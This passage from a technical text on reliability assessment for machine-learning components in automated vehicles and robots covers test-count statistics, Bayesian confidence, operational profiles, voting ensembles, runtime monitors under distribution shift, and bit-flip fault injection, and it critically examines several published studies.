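The added ones and twos account for the uncertainty that comes from sparse data. A sensor that never failed in 1,000 trials might still fail in the next one, so its estimated failure probability should not be zero. The on-demand formula gives the average failure probability after treating every value as equally likely before the test and updating on the results. The added numbers matter less as the number of trials grows.

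In the main example, the car ahead of an automated car swerves around a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes. This happens once every 50 hours, the automated car is certain to hit the stopped vehicle if it doesn't react, and one such collision in ten is fatal. If the automated car never reacted, there would be 0.002 fatal collisions per hour. The engineers allow one fatal collision per billion hours from this scenario, so the car may fail to react in only 1 of every 2 million encounters. Demonstrating that directly would take about 2 million staged encounters without a failure.

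The proposed design instead has separate camera, radar and lidar channels, and the car brakes if at least two of them signal it to. Suppose the three channels fail in 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 trials. Their estimated failure probabilities are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 (one example in the paper misprints them as ten times smaller). If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is about 1.1 in 100,000. A team that tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate. The estimated probability is still about 20 times the permitted figure, so the team would need more trials or better sensors even on these favourable assumptions.

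Independence between the channels matters as much here as independence between images did for the sign. If some condition blinded two channels in 1 encounter in 10,000, the vote would fail about ten times as often as calculated. A series of 1,000 trials would have about a 90 percent chance of missing that condition entirely. Werling and colleagues note, for example, that radar and lidar both have trouble distinguishing stationary objects from the background. They therefore estimate each channel's performance separately for each scenario, such as one with a stationary vehicle.

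They also represent shared causes in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. Rain, for instance, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the car's stopping distance. A model that treated these effects as unrelated would underestimate how often they combine to cause a collision.

Engineers run experiments on a test track to decide which conditions belong in the diagram. Werling and colleagues illustrate the design of such experiments with generated data. They found no effect from the angle of the stopped vehicle in 100 runs that changed one condition at a time, but they did find one in 96 runs that combined the conditions. The first design missed the effect because it varied the angle only at low speed, where the angle has no effect in the formula that generated the data.

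BMW's engineers model the distance at which a channel detects the vehicle, not only whether it does. A pass/fail threshold would count every late detection as a total failure, although braking late can still make a collision less severe. The engineers model complete misses separately because the car may then hit the vehicle at full speed.

A computer then simulates 100,000 encounters, drawing a speed, a position and angle for the stopped vehicle, and a detection distance for each channel in each one. It then calculates whether and how fast the car hits the vehicle, and uses accident data to convert the collision speed into a probability of injury. In the example, 5.6 encounters in 100,000 lead to a severe or fatal injury. At one encounter every 50 hours, this scenario alone causes about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ such injuries per hour, more than seven times the human rate.

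The simulation also showed that most of the risk came from encounters at high speed, where the channels detected the vehicle later and the car needed longer to stop. Lowering the system's top speed would have made the system available too rarely, so the engineers instead limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. This reduced the risk to the permitted level without any improvement to the neural networks. A component's permitted error rate can therefore change when engineers change how the vehicle drives.

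The simulated injury probability has a margin of error of about 20 percent, but this covers only the chance variation between simulated encounters. Simulating more encounters would narrow the margin without adding information about the sensors. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that the team may have overlooked a scenario or that traffic may change after release. BMW therefore monitors the cars in service and can switch the system off on particular stretches of road.

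## Measuring a learned component's reliability by test

After engineers calculate how often a component can be allowed to fail, they have to measure how often it actually fails. They can run the network on labelled inputs and count its mistakes, but the failure rate they measure depends on which inputs they choose.

### Error weighted by use

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, measure a classifier by its probability of misclassification per random input, or pmi:

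pmi = Σ Op(x) × I(x), summed over all inputs x

This is the sum Pai used for the sign detector. Here Op(x) is the operational profile, and I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies x and 0 otherwise. Images vary continuously, so for them an integral replaces the sum. An input that never occurs in use adds nothing to the pmi, even if the network misclassifies it.

A network misclassifies 0.1 percent of images in clear weather and 5 percent in fog. If fog makes up 1 percent of use, the network's probability of misclassification per input (pmi) is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149 percent. If fog makes up 10 percent, the pmi is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59 percent, about four times as high. Images taken in fog account for about a third of the errors in the first case and 85 percent in the second.

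Testers have good reason to include extra foggy images in a test set, since the network makes most of its mistakes in fog, and they can correct the failure rate afterwards. Suppose the network fails on 1 of 1,000 clear images and 50 of 1,000 foggy ones. The uncorrected failure rate is 2.55 percent, which is too high for a place with 10 percent fog. To correct it, testers multiply each failure by the share of such inputs in use and divide by their share in the test. Each clear failure then counts as 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 and each foggy failure as 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, which gives 11.8 failures in 2,000 tests, or 0.59 percent. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares several ways of picking a small set of tests that reveals many failures and still gives an accurate failure rate for actual use. One uses this kind of correction, known as the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator.

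### How many tests without a failure

Suppose a team wants to claim that the pmi is below some limit p, and the network passes n independent tests drawn from the operational profile. If the true rate were p, the chance of passing them all would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, the team needs this chance to be at most 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. To support a claim of 1 error in 10,000, the team needs 29,956 tests without a failure, about 47,400 if it allows for one failure, or about 63,000 if it allows for two. The same formula gives the 15,000 approaches needed to check the taxiing aircraft's sign detector.

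Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95 percent confidence" means a component worse than the limit would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing. It is easy to misread this as a 95 percent chance that a component that passes is good enough.

The test can also reject components that are better than claimed. A network that errs once in 100,000 inputs, a rate ten times lower than claimed, would fail the 29,956-test trial about a quarter of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, it would need an error rate nearly 60 times lower than claimed.

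Measuring a failure rate takes many more tests than showing that it is below a limit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the number of tests needed as n ≥ (z ÷ d)² × p̂, where p̂ is the measured failure rate, d is the acceptable margin on either side and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. To measure a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within a tenth of its value, a team would need about 3.8 million labelled tests. Labelling takes so long that the paper recommends generating some of the tests by simulation.

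These numbers apply only to the profile that supplied the tests. If 1 percent of the 29,956 images are foggy, the test includes about 300 foggy images, and 300 successes only support a claim of 1 error in 100 in fog. If the maker sells the car in a place where 10 percent of images are foggy, the same test cannot rule out an overall error rate of about 1 in 1,000, ten times the rate originally claimed.

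### Rates too low to test

For strict reliability requirements, the formula gives an impossible amount of testing. Civil aviation requires some systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and showing this would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a system that only just meets it has about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*). Each aircraft may also have many such systems.

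They prefer a Bayesian calculation, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the test results. If the assessor starts with no opinion and sees T hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is T ÷ (T + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, a team must already have tested for a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

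Testing several copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculate that ten copies of their flight system would run for an average of 114,155 years before the first failure, and 10,000 copies for 114 years. They thought a project could rarely afford more than ten copies of a flight computer. A car maker can run 10,000 copies of a neural network quite cheaply, but each copy would need different, correctly labelled scenes.

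A team also cannot reach very low failure rates by fixing each fault as it appears. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over five fixes. They estimated that, at one input a minute, the program would need about 17 fixes to reach one failure in a billion hours. Finding the last fault would take some 22 billion test cases, which would take 42 years to run at 1,000 times normal speed.

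### Adding evidence from before the test

An assessor who already has good reason to trust a component needs fewer tests, but it is hard to express that trust without exaggerating it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify so many numbers. Conservative Bayesian inference needs far fewer. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only the lowest credible failure rate and the probability θ that the component meets an engineering goal ε.

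Infinitely many sets of beliefs fit these statements, and Zhao and colleagues prove which of them gives the least confidence in the claim. When there are no failures, this most sceptical assessor thinks that only two rates are possible: exactly ε, with probability θ, or a rate barely above the claimed limit p. After n successes, the confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

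The table applies this formula to the claim of 1 error in 10,000, for a team whose goal was 1 in a million.

| Prior probability that the network meets the goal | Tests without a failure for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 7,500 |
| 50% | About 29,700 |
| 10% | About 51,900 |

A strong prior belief cuts the number of tests to a quarter of the 29,956 above, and a weak one raises it by nearly three-quarters. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for the claim that automated cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers. They calculate that supporting the claim takes 69 million miles without a death with a 90 percent prior belief in it, 476 million with a 10 percent prior belief, and 275 million by the classical method.

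No amount of testing with this method can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has not specified how likely failure rates below that goal are. A failure can also greatly increase the testing required. In one of the paper's examples with a single death, the car needs 3.9 billion miles to support the claim, compared with 1.15 billion under a standard Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely.

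The argument then depends on where the 90 percent comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem without learned parts, such as one that brings the car to a stop, since engineers can verify it by conventional means. That is reasonable for a whole car but doesn't help with the network itself. Littlewood and Strigini show that a maker's record with earlier networks would be weak evidence. After n successes in n similar projects, an assessor who started with no opinion should give the next one a probability of success of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so reaching 90 percent would take eight successes out of eight. A success here is a network that errs less than once in a million inputs, which is much harder to establish than the claim the maker is trying to support.

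In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) extend the method to components that can fail in two ways. Their example is a monitor that checks a car's planned manoeuvres and either allows them or intervenes, so it can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. If a test produces no failures, it makes no difference whether the assessor distinguishes the two kinds of failure.

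After one failure, the number of later successes needed to restore confidence depends heavily on whether the log records the type of failure. Suppose the assessor has set a floor for the total failure rate but not for each type. The assessor's beliefs then allow for the possibility that a good monitor never misses a danger. In that case, a single recorded miss would prove that this monitor isn't a good one, and no number of later successes could restore the lost confidence. With a floor for each type, the number becomes finite, but in one case it is still about 1,000 times higher than if the log had recorded only "a failure". So a less detailed log can make a component look better, even with a method designed to be pessimistic.

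Recording the type of failure is difficult. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, engineers can't tell from the log whether braking was necessary. They have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and Salako and Muhammad don't model the errors engineers may make in doing so.

They also consider an assessor who isn't sure that the tests are independent. As successes accumulate, this assessor's confidence in the claim rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run of successes may mean only that the conditions stayed easy, as in a month of sunshine.

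### Starting again after retraining

When a network fails a test, its developers will usually retrain it and test it again. An ordinary software repair may change a few lines of code, but retraining can adjust parameters throughout the network, so its answers may change even on images it used to classify correctly. Littlewood and Strigini warned that, even in ordinary software, there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and only a long run without failures can show that the fix did none. Strictly speaking, the count of 29,956 tests therefore restarts from zero after retraining.

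A team can quickly test a new network on images it has kept from earlier tests. But if the developers used failures on those images to decide what to retrain, the results on them are no longer independent evidence of the network's reliability. The network may have improved on those images but not on similar ones, so the team needs new test images.

Results from the old version can still count for something if there is reason to think the new version is at least as good. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much, for a car whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a death:

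| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Additional miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

In the last row, the new version needs more miles than the old one needed from the start, because the assessor was 90 percent confident that the old version met the goal but is less confident that the new version is no worse than the old. Even 1 percent doubt about this adds more than a quarter to the original mileage. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to another city.

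### Dividing the inputs into cells

The count of successes treats each test image as a single point. Dong and colleagues also wanted to use evidence of robustness, meaning that a network still gives the right answer when an image changes slightly. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate how often each cell occurs in use. The researchers do this by spreading each recorded data point into a small hump and adding up the humps.
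3. Estimate the share of inputs in each cell that the network gets wrong, by trying random inputs from the cell.
4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results to get the pmi.

They first applied it to a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a square and the network has to assign it to one of two classes, such as red and green traffic lights. Points with different labels were at least 0.004013 apart, so the researchers divided the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004. The estimated pmi was 0.0049. Weighting all cells equally gave only 0.0030, because the errors lay near the middle of the square, where inputs were common.

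The network's error on the test data was 0.018, almost four times the estimate. The gap is odd, because the error on data drawn from the operational profile is itself an estimate of the pmi. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the network's robustness, but their way of labelling cells could also produce it. Most cells contain no data, and in those cells the method treats the label the network gives most often as correct. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method counts it as right. The humps are also about 50 times as wide as a cell, which blurs the profile where the errors are.

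Results for two more artificial data sets fit this explanation. The gap is widest for the sparse data, where the network must label the most empty cells, though a network trained on dense data also tends to make fewer errors.

| | Siemens challenge | Sparse data | Dense data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on test data | 0.0180 | 0.0800 | 0.0079 |
| Estimated pmi | 0.004891 | 0.008290 | 0.005249 |
| Published "variance" | 0.000004 | 0.000014 | 0.000002 |
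| Published upper bound | 0.004899 | 0.008319 | 0.005252 |
| Upper bound if that is the variance | 0.0088 | 0.0156 | 0.0080 |

The published upper bounds do not match the paper's formula and variances. The formula sets the 97.5 percent bound at the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Applied to the published variances, it gives the much higher numbers in the last row. It gives the published bounds, to within rounding, only if the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations.

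If so, the bounds lie within half a percent of the estimates. They cover only chance variation in the estimates for each cell, and in all three cases the error on the test data is far above the upper bound.

### From points to images and robots

A small colour photograph contains thousands of numbers, and the number of cells grows exponentially with that count. Dong and colleagues therefore used a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers and estimated the operational profile from those. They then sampled a limited number of images, tested the classifier on slightly altered versions of each, and averaged the error rates, weighting images from common regions more heavily.

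This weighting seems to count the profile twice. The method assumes that images appear in the data as often as in use, so a random sample already contains more of the common ones. In the fog example, suppose clear and foggy scenes take up equal room in the compressed space. With 10 percent fog, 90 percent of the sampled images are clear, and each of them gets nine times the weight of a foggy one. Foggy images then carry about 1 percent of the total weight, and the estimated pmi is 0.16 percent, whereas an unweighted average of the sample would give the true value of 0.59 percent.

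For handwritten digits and small photographs, the researchers compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from deliberately altered images. On the photographs, adversarial training raised the test error from 8.5 to 16.3 percent but lowered the estimated pmi. Which number a buyer should believe depends on whether the images in use differ from the recorded ones by random pixel noise, as the method assumes, or by changes in lighting, weather and distance.

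The method also assumes that images with different correct labels differ enough to fall into different cells. For the photographs, two images in the same cell can differ by up to a tenth of the brightness range in every pixel. In conditions such as thick fog, where a detector most needs testing, a pedestrian may stand out from the background by less than that, so an image with a person and one without could fall into the same cell.

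Dong and colleagues then tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipes and gas tanks and returns to a docking cage. They began with a hazard and operability study of the data passing between its software modules. They applied the guide words "wrong value" to the data passing from object detection to path planning and identified a misclassified object as a possible fault, which could cause erratic navigation, a collision or a failed inspection. The remedies they suggested included acoustic guidance and keeping a greater distance when the classification was uncertain.

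The researchers turned each such chain of events into a branch of a fault tree. The top event was the vehicle coming too close to the equipment, and the misclassification was one of the basic events at the bottom. In principle, a team could set a tolerable probability for the top event and derive a permitted pmi from it. The researchers proposed the safety record of human divers and remote operators as the standard, but found that suitable data may not exist. They set no numerical target, so they had no permitted value to compare with the estimated pmi.

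Their other vehicle was a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training had lowered the estimated pmi for the underwater vehicle but seemed possibly harmful for the robot. The detector's mean average precision, a standard score with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.80 on test images, and to 0.52 for one-way signs.

For both vehicles, the estimates converged as the researchers sampled more images. This shows that the sample was large enough, but a biased method would also converge, on the wrong value. The estimates cover only errors in classifying objects. Dong and colleagues left errors of position, timing and tracking to future work, although any of these could also bring a vehicle too close to the equipment. They acknowledge that several of their assumptions are hard to justify, but doubt that any existing method is equally rigorous with weaker assumptions.

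### When the operational profile is unknown or changes

Dong and colleagues assume that the data represent actual use, but concede that they often don't. Developers usually collect similar numbers of images of each class so that the network learns all of them, and may not know where customers will use the product. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that a public data set is only a stand-in for the operational profile until someone shows how the two are related. In its example, GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. A user who needs both skills equally often would see about 73 percent correct answers, and one who needs the first skill nine times as often as the second would see about 87 percent.

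An assessor who is uncertain of the profile can calculate with a range. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses groups of language-model agents, does this with the imprecise Dirichlet model. The assessor counts how often each context appears in a log and adds a small number of imaginary entries. Assigning none of them to a given context gives the low end of the range for its share, and assigning all of them gives the high end. Suppose a log of 100 drives contains one in fog, and the assessor adds two imaginary drives. The share of fog is then between 1 in 102 and 3 in 102, and the pmi of the network in the fog example is between 0.15 and 0.24 percent. With 100 foggy drives in a log of 10,000, the range almost disappears.

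A longer log narrows the range only if future drives resemble past ones. It also provides no information about kinds of error that no test has revealed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) aims to bound the probability of meeting such a failure in use. Testers can concentrate on difficult inputs if they know how much more or less often each input occurs in the test than in use, and if no input is too heavily underrepresented. Under these conditions, the probability of an unseen failure never rises as testing continues and eventually approaches zero. The proof requires correct labels and a known profile of use, so the method helps a team find unexpected failures in a familiar environment, but not in one the team has misjudged.

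If the environment changes after the test, the remedy depends on what has changed. If fog becomes more common and nothing else changes, the team can keep its error rates for clear and foggy weather and reweight them to match the new mix. If pedestrians start wearing a new kind of reflective jacket and the error rate in clear weather rises, the weather log will not show the change. Reweighting by weather cannot correct for it, so the team needs newly labelled images.

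*Available Guardrails* (2026) measures the effects of both kinds of change on a classifier of user requests that can decline to answer when unsure. When irrelevant requests rose to 30 percent of the total, only 75.3 percent of its answers were correct. Exact reweighting brought this back to 93.5 percent, but the system then answered only 45.5 percent of requests. When the correct answers changed but the requests looked the same, reweighting could not correct for the change. With 5 percent of this kind of shift, new labels restored accuracy to 91.3 percent but roughly halved the number of requests answered. At 10 percent, the recalibrated system declined every request.

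Monitoring was too slow to protect the people already using the system. It detected a 2.5 percent shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3 percent of the time. Someone must also establish the correct answer for each check.

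## Experiments with redundancy, monitors and injected faults

An FMEA ends with a list of actions. For a learned component, the usual actions are to add more models and let them vote, to add a runtime monitor that triggers a fallback, or to protect the hardware. Researchers can measure how many failures an action prevents by running the same inputs with and without it and counting the errors.

### Voting and shared errors

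Suppose three classifiers each err on 5 percent of inputs, and the system accepts any answer that at least two of them give. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725 percent of inputs, about a seventh of the rate for one classifier. Suppose instead that 4 of the 5 percentage points are inputs that all three get wrong, such as signs covered in snow, and only the remaining errors are independent. The system then errs on about 4 percent of inputs. Both results are calculations made for this reference. Each classifier is equally accurate in both cases, but common-cause failures remove most of the benefit of having three.

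In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson showed by experiment that these separately written versions can still fail together, as *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) recounts. Learned models often have even more in common, including their training data. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, 87 percent of them on average chose the same wrong answer.

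*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) was an early attempt to fit redundancy into the functional safety standards. ISO 26262 lets engineers treat three or more independent hardware faults as safe. Morikawa and Matsubara suggested treating simultaneous wrong outputs from three or more learned components the same way, provided the components work independently. To ensure this, they wanted the components to have different inputs, or different models, training data and development teams.

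### A traffic-sign vote weighted by FMEA

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* uses an FMEA to weight each model's vote. The worksheet lists eight failure modes, including late output, a blocked camera and hardware failure, but the paper mainly analyses one, misreading one sign as another.

The researchers gave every possible misreading a severity level. Level 0 (0 points) poses no safety risk, such as reading a pedestrian crossing sign as a school crossing sign. Level 1 (1 point) has minor effects. Level 2 (10 points) could cause a serious accident, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80. They left out the detection score because the system reads signs in real time. They measured how often each misreading occurred instead of estimating it. A model's risk score is the sum of probability times points over all misreadings, and its voting weight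 is inversely proportional to that score.

The three models were AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, all trained on the same set of German traffic signs. Half of the 12,630 test images served to set the weights, which came to 0.126, 0.301 and 0.573. The other half produced these results:

| System | Accuracy | Safety score | Level 2 errors | Level 1 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 91.26% | 45 | 155 |
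| VGG16 | 97.37% | 96.02% | 20 | 62 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 96.98% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 96.69% | 17 | 56 |
| Soft vote | 98.32% | 97.12% | 14 | 47 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.40% | 97.92% | 11 | 24 |

The safety score is 1 ÷ (1 + risk score). A soft vote adds the probabilities the models assign to each sign, and the weighted version first multiplies each model's probabilities by that model's weight.

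The majority vote did worse than EfficientNetB0 alone. If the three models had erred independently, at least two would have been wrong on about 0.3 percent of images, but the majority vote erred on 2.1 percent. The models were evidently wrong on many of the same images. The researchers also used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest model, when all three disagreed.

The weighted soft vote had the best safety score, but it classified only 17 more of the 6,315 images correctly than EfficientNetB0 did and made only 6 fewer level 2 errors. In another test, with the images divided differently, the weighted soft vote made 14 level 2 errors and EfficientNetB0 made 16. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

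The safety scores also depend on the severity levels, which are a matter of judgement. For example, the researchers put a stop sign read as "go right" at level 0, although a car that makes this mistake may not stop. Systems can also rank differently on accuracy than on safety. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to choose the weights, the soft vote's accuracy rose to 98.50 percent, but the vote made 13 level 2 errors and 42 level 1 errors.

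The researchers then altered the images to mislead the models. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel slightly, in one step, in the direction that most increases the model's error. Projected gradient descent repeats smaller steps, here ten times. These are the results on the German signs at the stronger of two settings:

| System | Accuracy, one step | Accuracy, ten steps | Level 2 errors, ten steps |
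|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 96.77% | 51.12% | 169 |
| Majority vote | 97.57% | 61.69% | 324 |
| Soft vote | 98.03% | 61.87% | 70 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.13% | 62.17% | 48 |

Under the ten-step attack, every voting method misread more than a third of the signs. The methods were almost equally accurate, but the weighted soft vote made far fewer dangerous errors than the majority vote. Most of that improvement came from adding up probabilities, and a smaller part came from the FMEA weights.

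The study compares the votes with AlexNet, which makes the gain look larger than a comparison with EfficientNetB0 would. Voting may account for little of even the 11-point gain over EfficientNetB0. The researchers also tried a weighted vote that counts only each model's chosen answer, so a model with more than half the total weight decides the result alone. EfficientNetB0 may have had that much weight, because its results on unaltered images in the later test were identical to the vote's. Under the ten-step attack, however, the weighted vote scored 60.86 percent and EfficientNetB0 scored 51.12 percent. This difference suggests that the researchers tested the votes and the single models on different altered images. If so, combining the models may have added closer to 1 point than 11.

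On a set of Arabic signs under the same attack, the weighted soft vote was barely more accurate than EfficientNetB0 (92.8 versus 92.2 percent), but it made 14 level 2 errors compared with EfficientNetB0's 42. The study therefore gives some evidence that this kind of vote reduces dangerous misreadings, but much weaker evidence that it improves accuracy.

### What monitors observe

A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches a learned component in use. Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, reviewed 186 studies and found it among the main ways in which engineers deal with uncertainty. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish monitors by what they observe:

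- A domain monitor uses other sensors to check that the system is inside its operational design domain.
- An input monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data.
- A model monitor looks for signs of error in the network's internal values or its output.

Every monitor trades missed failures against false alarms. A monitor that rejected 40 percent of images at random would catch about 40 percent of the network's errors, so a monitor is informative only if the share of errors it catches is larger than the share of images it rejects.

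The monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* does little better than chance by this standard. It predicts whether an object detector will miss something, using learned fuzzy rules that sort driving conditions by how closely they resemble typical examples. Its inputs are the weather, road type, time of day, and image properties such as brightness, contrast and blur. From 6,127 road images, it learned ten groups of conditions and marked two as unreliable, one of them a clear night on a city street with a dark, low-contrast image. An engineer can read these rules and use them to write the operational design domain, which is an advantage over a second neural network.

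The researchers then tested the monitor on images from inside that domain. It wrongly rejected only 1.4 percent of all images, but it caught just 4 percent of the detector's errors while rejecting 3 percent of images. It caught none of the errors the researchers classed as hazardous, in which the detector missed a stopped car ahead. A neural-network monitor caught about 85 percent of the hazardous errors, but it rejected 77 percent of images to do so.

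The researchers attribute the small gain to the domain, which already excludes the unreliable conditions, leaving little to improve. But the detector still erred on about 41 percent of the images in that domain, so many errors remained for a monitor to catch. The comparison between monitors is also rough. Caught and missed errors should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the published totals range from 40 to 47 percent of images.

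### Monitors under distribution shift

Dario and colleagues tested their three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle. The input monitor checked four properties of the image, such as brightness and the number of edges. The model monitor compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections in training.

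The network made errors, including poorly placed boxes, on 20 percent of 2,212 synthetic runway images not used in its training. The three monitors together caught 48 percent of the errors, but they also rejected correct results on 31 percent of all images, bringing total rejections to 41 percent. The network was still wrong on almost 18 percent of the images they accepted.

The researchers then added fog, blur, noise and brightness to the images. The percentages below are calculated from their published results. "Caught" means the share of the network's errors that the monitor rejected.

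| Images | Network errs | Input monitor: rejected / caught | Model monitor: rejected / caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 19% / 20% | 11% / 20% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 95% / 96% | 17% / 27% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% / 16% | 17% / 16% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 13% / 6% |

On unaltered images, the model monitor caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have, while the input monitor did no better than chance. In heavy noise, the model monitor missed almost all the errors, and the input monitor appropriately rejected everything. Testing only on noise would therefore have made the input monitor look perfect. In heavy fog, the input monitor also rejected nearly everything, although the network was still right on 71 percent of the images. Neither monitor helped with medium frosted blur.

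A monitor can instead learn from the detector's past mistakes. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained one to predict when a detector would miss a person by comparing the detector's internal values with those of a general-purpose vision network. The detector found 64.3 percent of the people across all images, and 84.5 percent in the images the monitor accepted when its threshold was set for 5 percent false alarms. Some of that increase may come from rejecting crowded images, which have more people to miss. In accepted images with rain, snow or fog, the detector found 71.4 percent of the people. Across six kinds of unfamiliar image, including cartoons and tattoos, the average was 34.2 percent.

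False-alarm rates can change in use too. *RESCUE* (2026) set a robot monitor's false-alarm rate to 5 percent on validation data, but the rate was 26.5 percent in the evaluation. The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) keeps adjusting its threshold after deployment. In simulation, its false-alarm rate mostly stayed between 8 and 9 percent, but rose to between 19 and 37 percent under compound drift, when failures became frequent.

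Statistical guarantees depend on the same assumption. The monitor in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) met its 90 percent coverage guarantee on traffic data from Waymo, a driverless-car company. The researchers drew the calibration and test scenarios at random from the same collection, so the result doesn't show that the guarantee would hold in a different city or different weather.

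### Fallbacks can fail too

After an alarm, the system needs a safer fallback. A car can slow down, hand control to the driver or stop, and a power grid can disconnect some customers to protect the rest. Each fallback has its own failure modes. If a car stops on a motorway, for instance, another vehicle may hit it from behind.

Morikawa and Matsubara therefore called for an FMEA of the monitor and the learned component together, covering common-cause failures and failures that spread from one to the other. If the analysis shows the two are sufficiently independent, engineers can treat the learned component as not safety-related and apply its original safety requirements to the monitor. A monitor that shares a camera with the detector would have difficulty meeting this condition, because a dirty lens could affect both.

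Even a low false-alarm rate can cause frequent interruptions, because cameras produce many images a second. At ten images a second, a monitor with a false alarm on 1 image in 10,000 would interrupt the drive 3.6 times an hour if the false alarms were independent. Requiring five alarms in a row would remove most of these interruptions, but it would delay the response to a real hazard by almost half a second, in which a car at 25 miles per hour travels about 5 metres. This requirement would help less if false alarms came in runs, which is likely because successive images often look alike.

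A monitor could have a good detection score and still prevent few failures, because even a correct alarm can come too late. *RESCUE* estimated the last moment at which an intervention was still worthwhile. Under one of the two interventions it studied, every real monitor raised its alarm after that moment in more than half of the episodes that allowed a comparison.

The fallback also needs its own test. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a vehicle with one monitor that compares different perception models and another that checks for unfamiliar scenes. Both worked in an initial evaluation, but the researchers had not yet validated the automatic switch to the fallback. An FMEA of this vehicle would therefore count the monitors as a way to detect the failure, but not yet to prevent the accident.

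### Flipping bits

Voting and monitoring are mainly remedies for errors that a network learned in training. For random hardware failures, such as when radiation changes a 0 to a 1 in memory, engineers use fault injection, in which they cause the fault on purpose:

1. They run the network without a fault and record its output.
2. They choose a number inside the network and flip one of its bits.
3. They run the network again on the same input and check whether the output has changed.
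4. They repeat this for many faults and calculate the share that changed the output.

The number can be a weight, which is set during training and used for every input, or an activation, an intermediate result that depends on the input. The effect of a flip depends on which bit flips and on the number's original value. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸ but turns 2 into 0. Flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 changes it by less than a ten-millionth.

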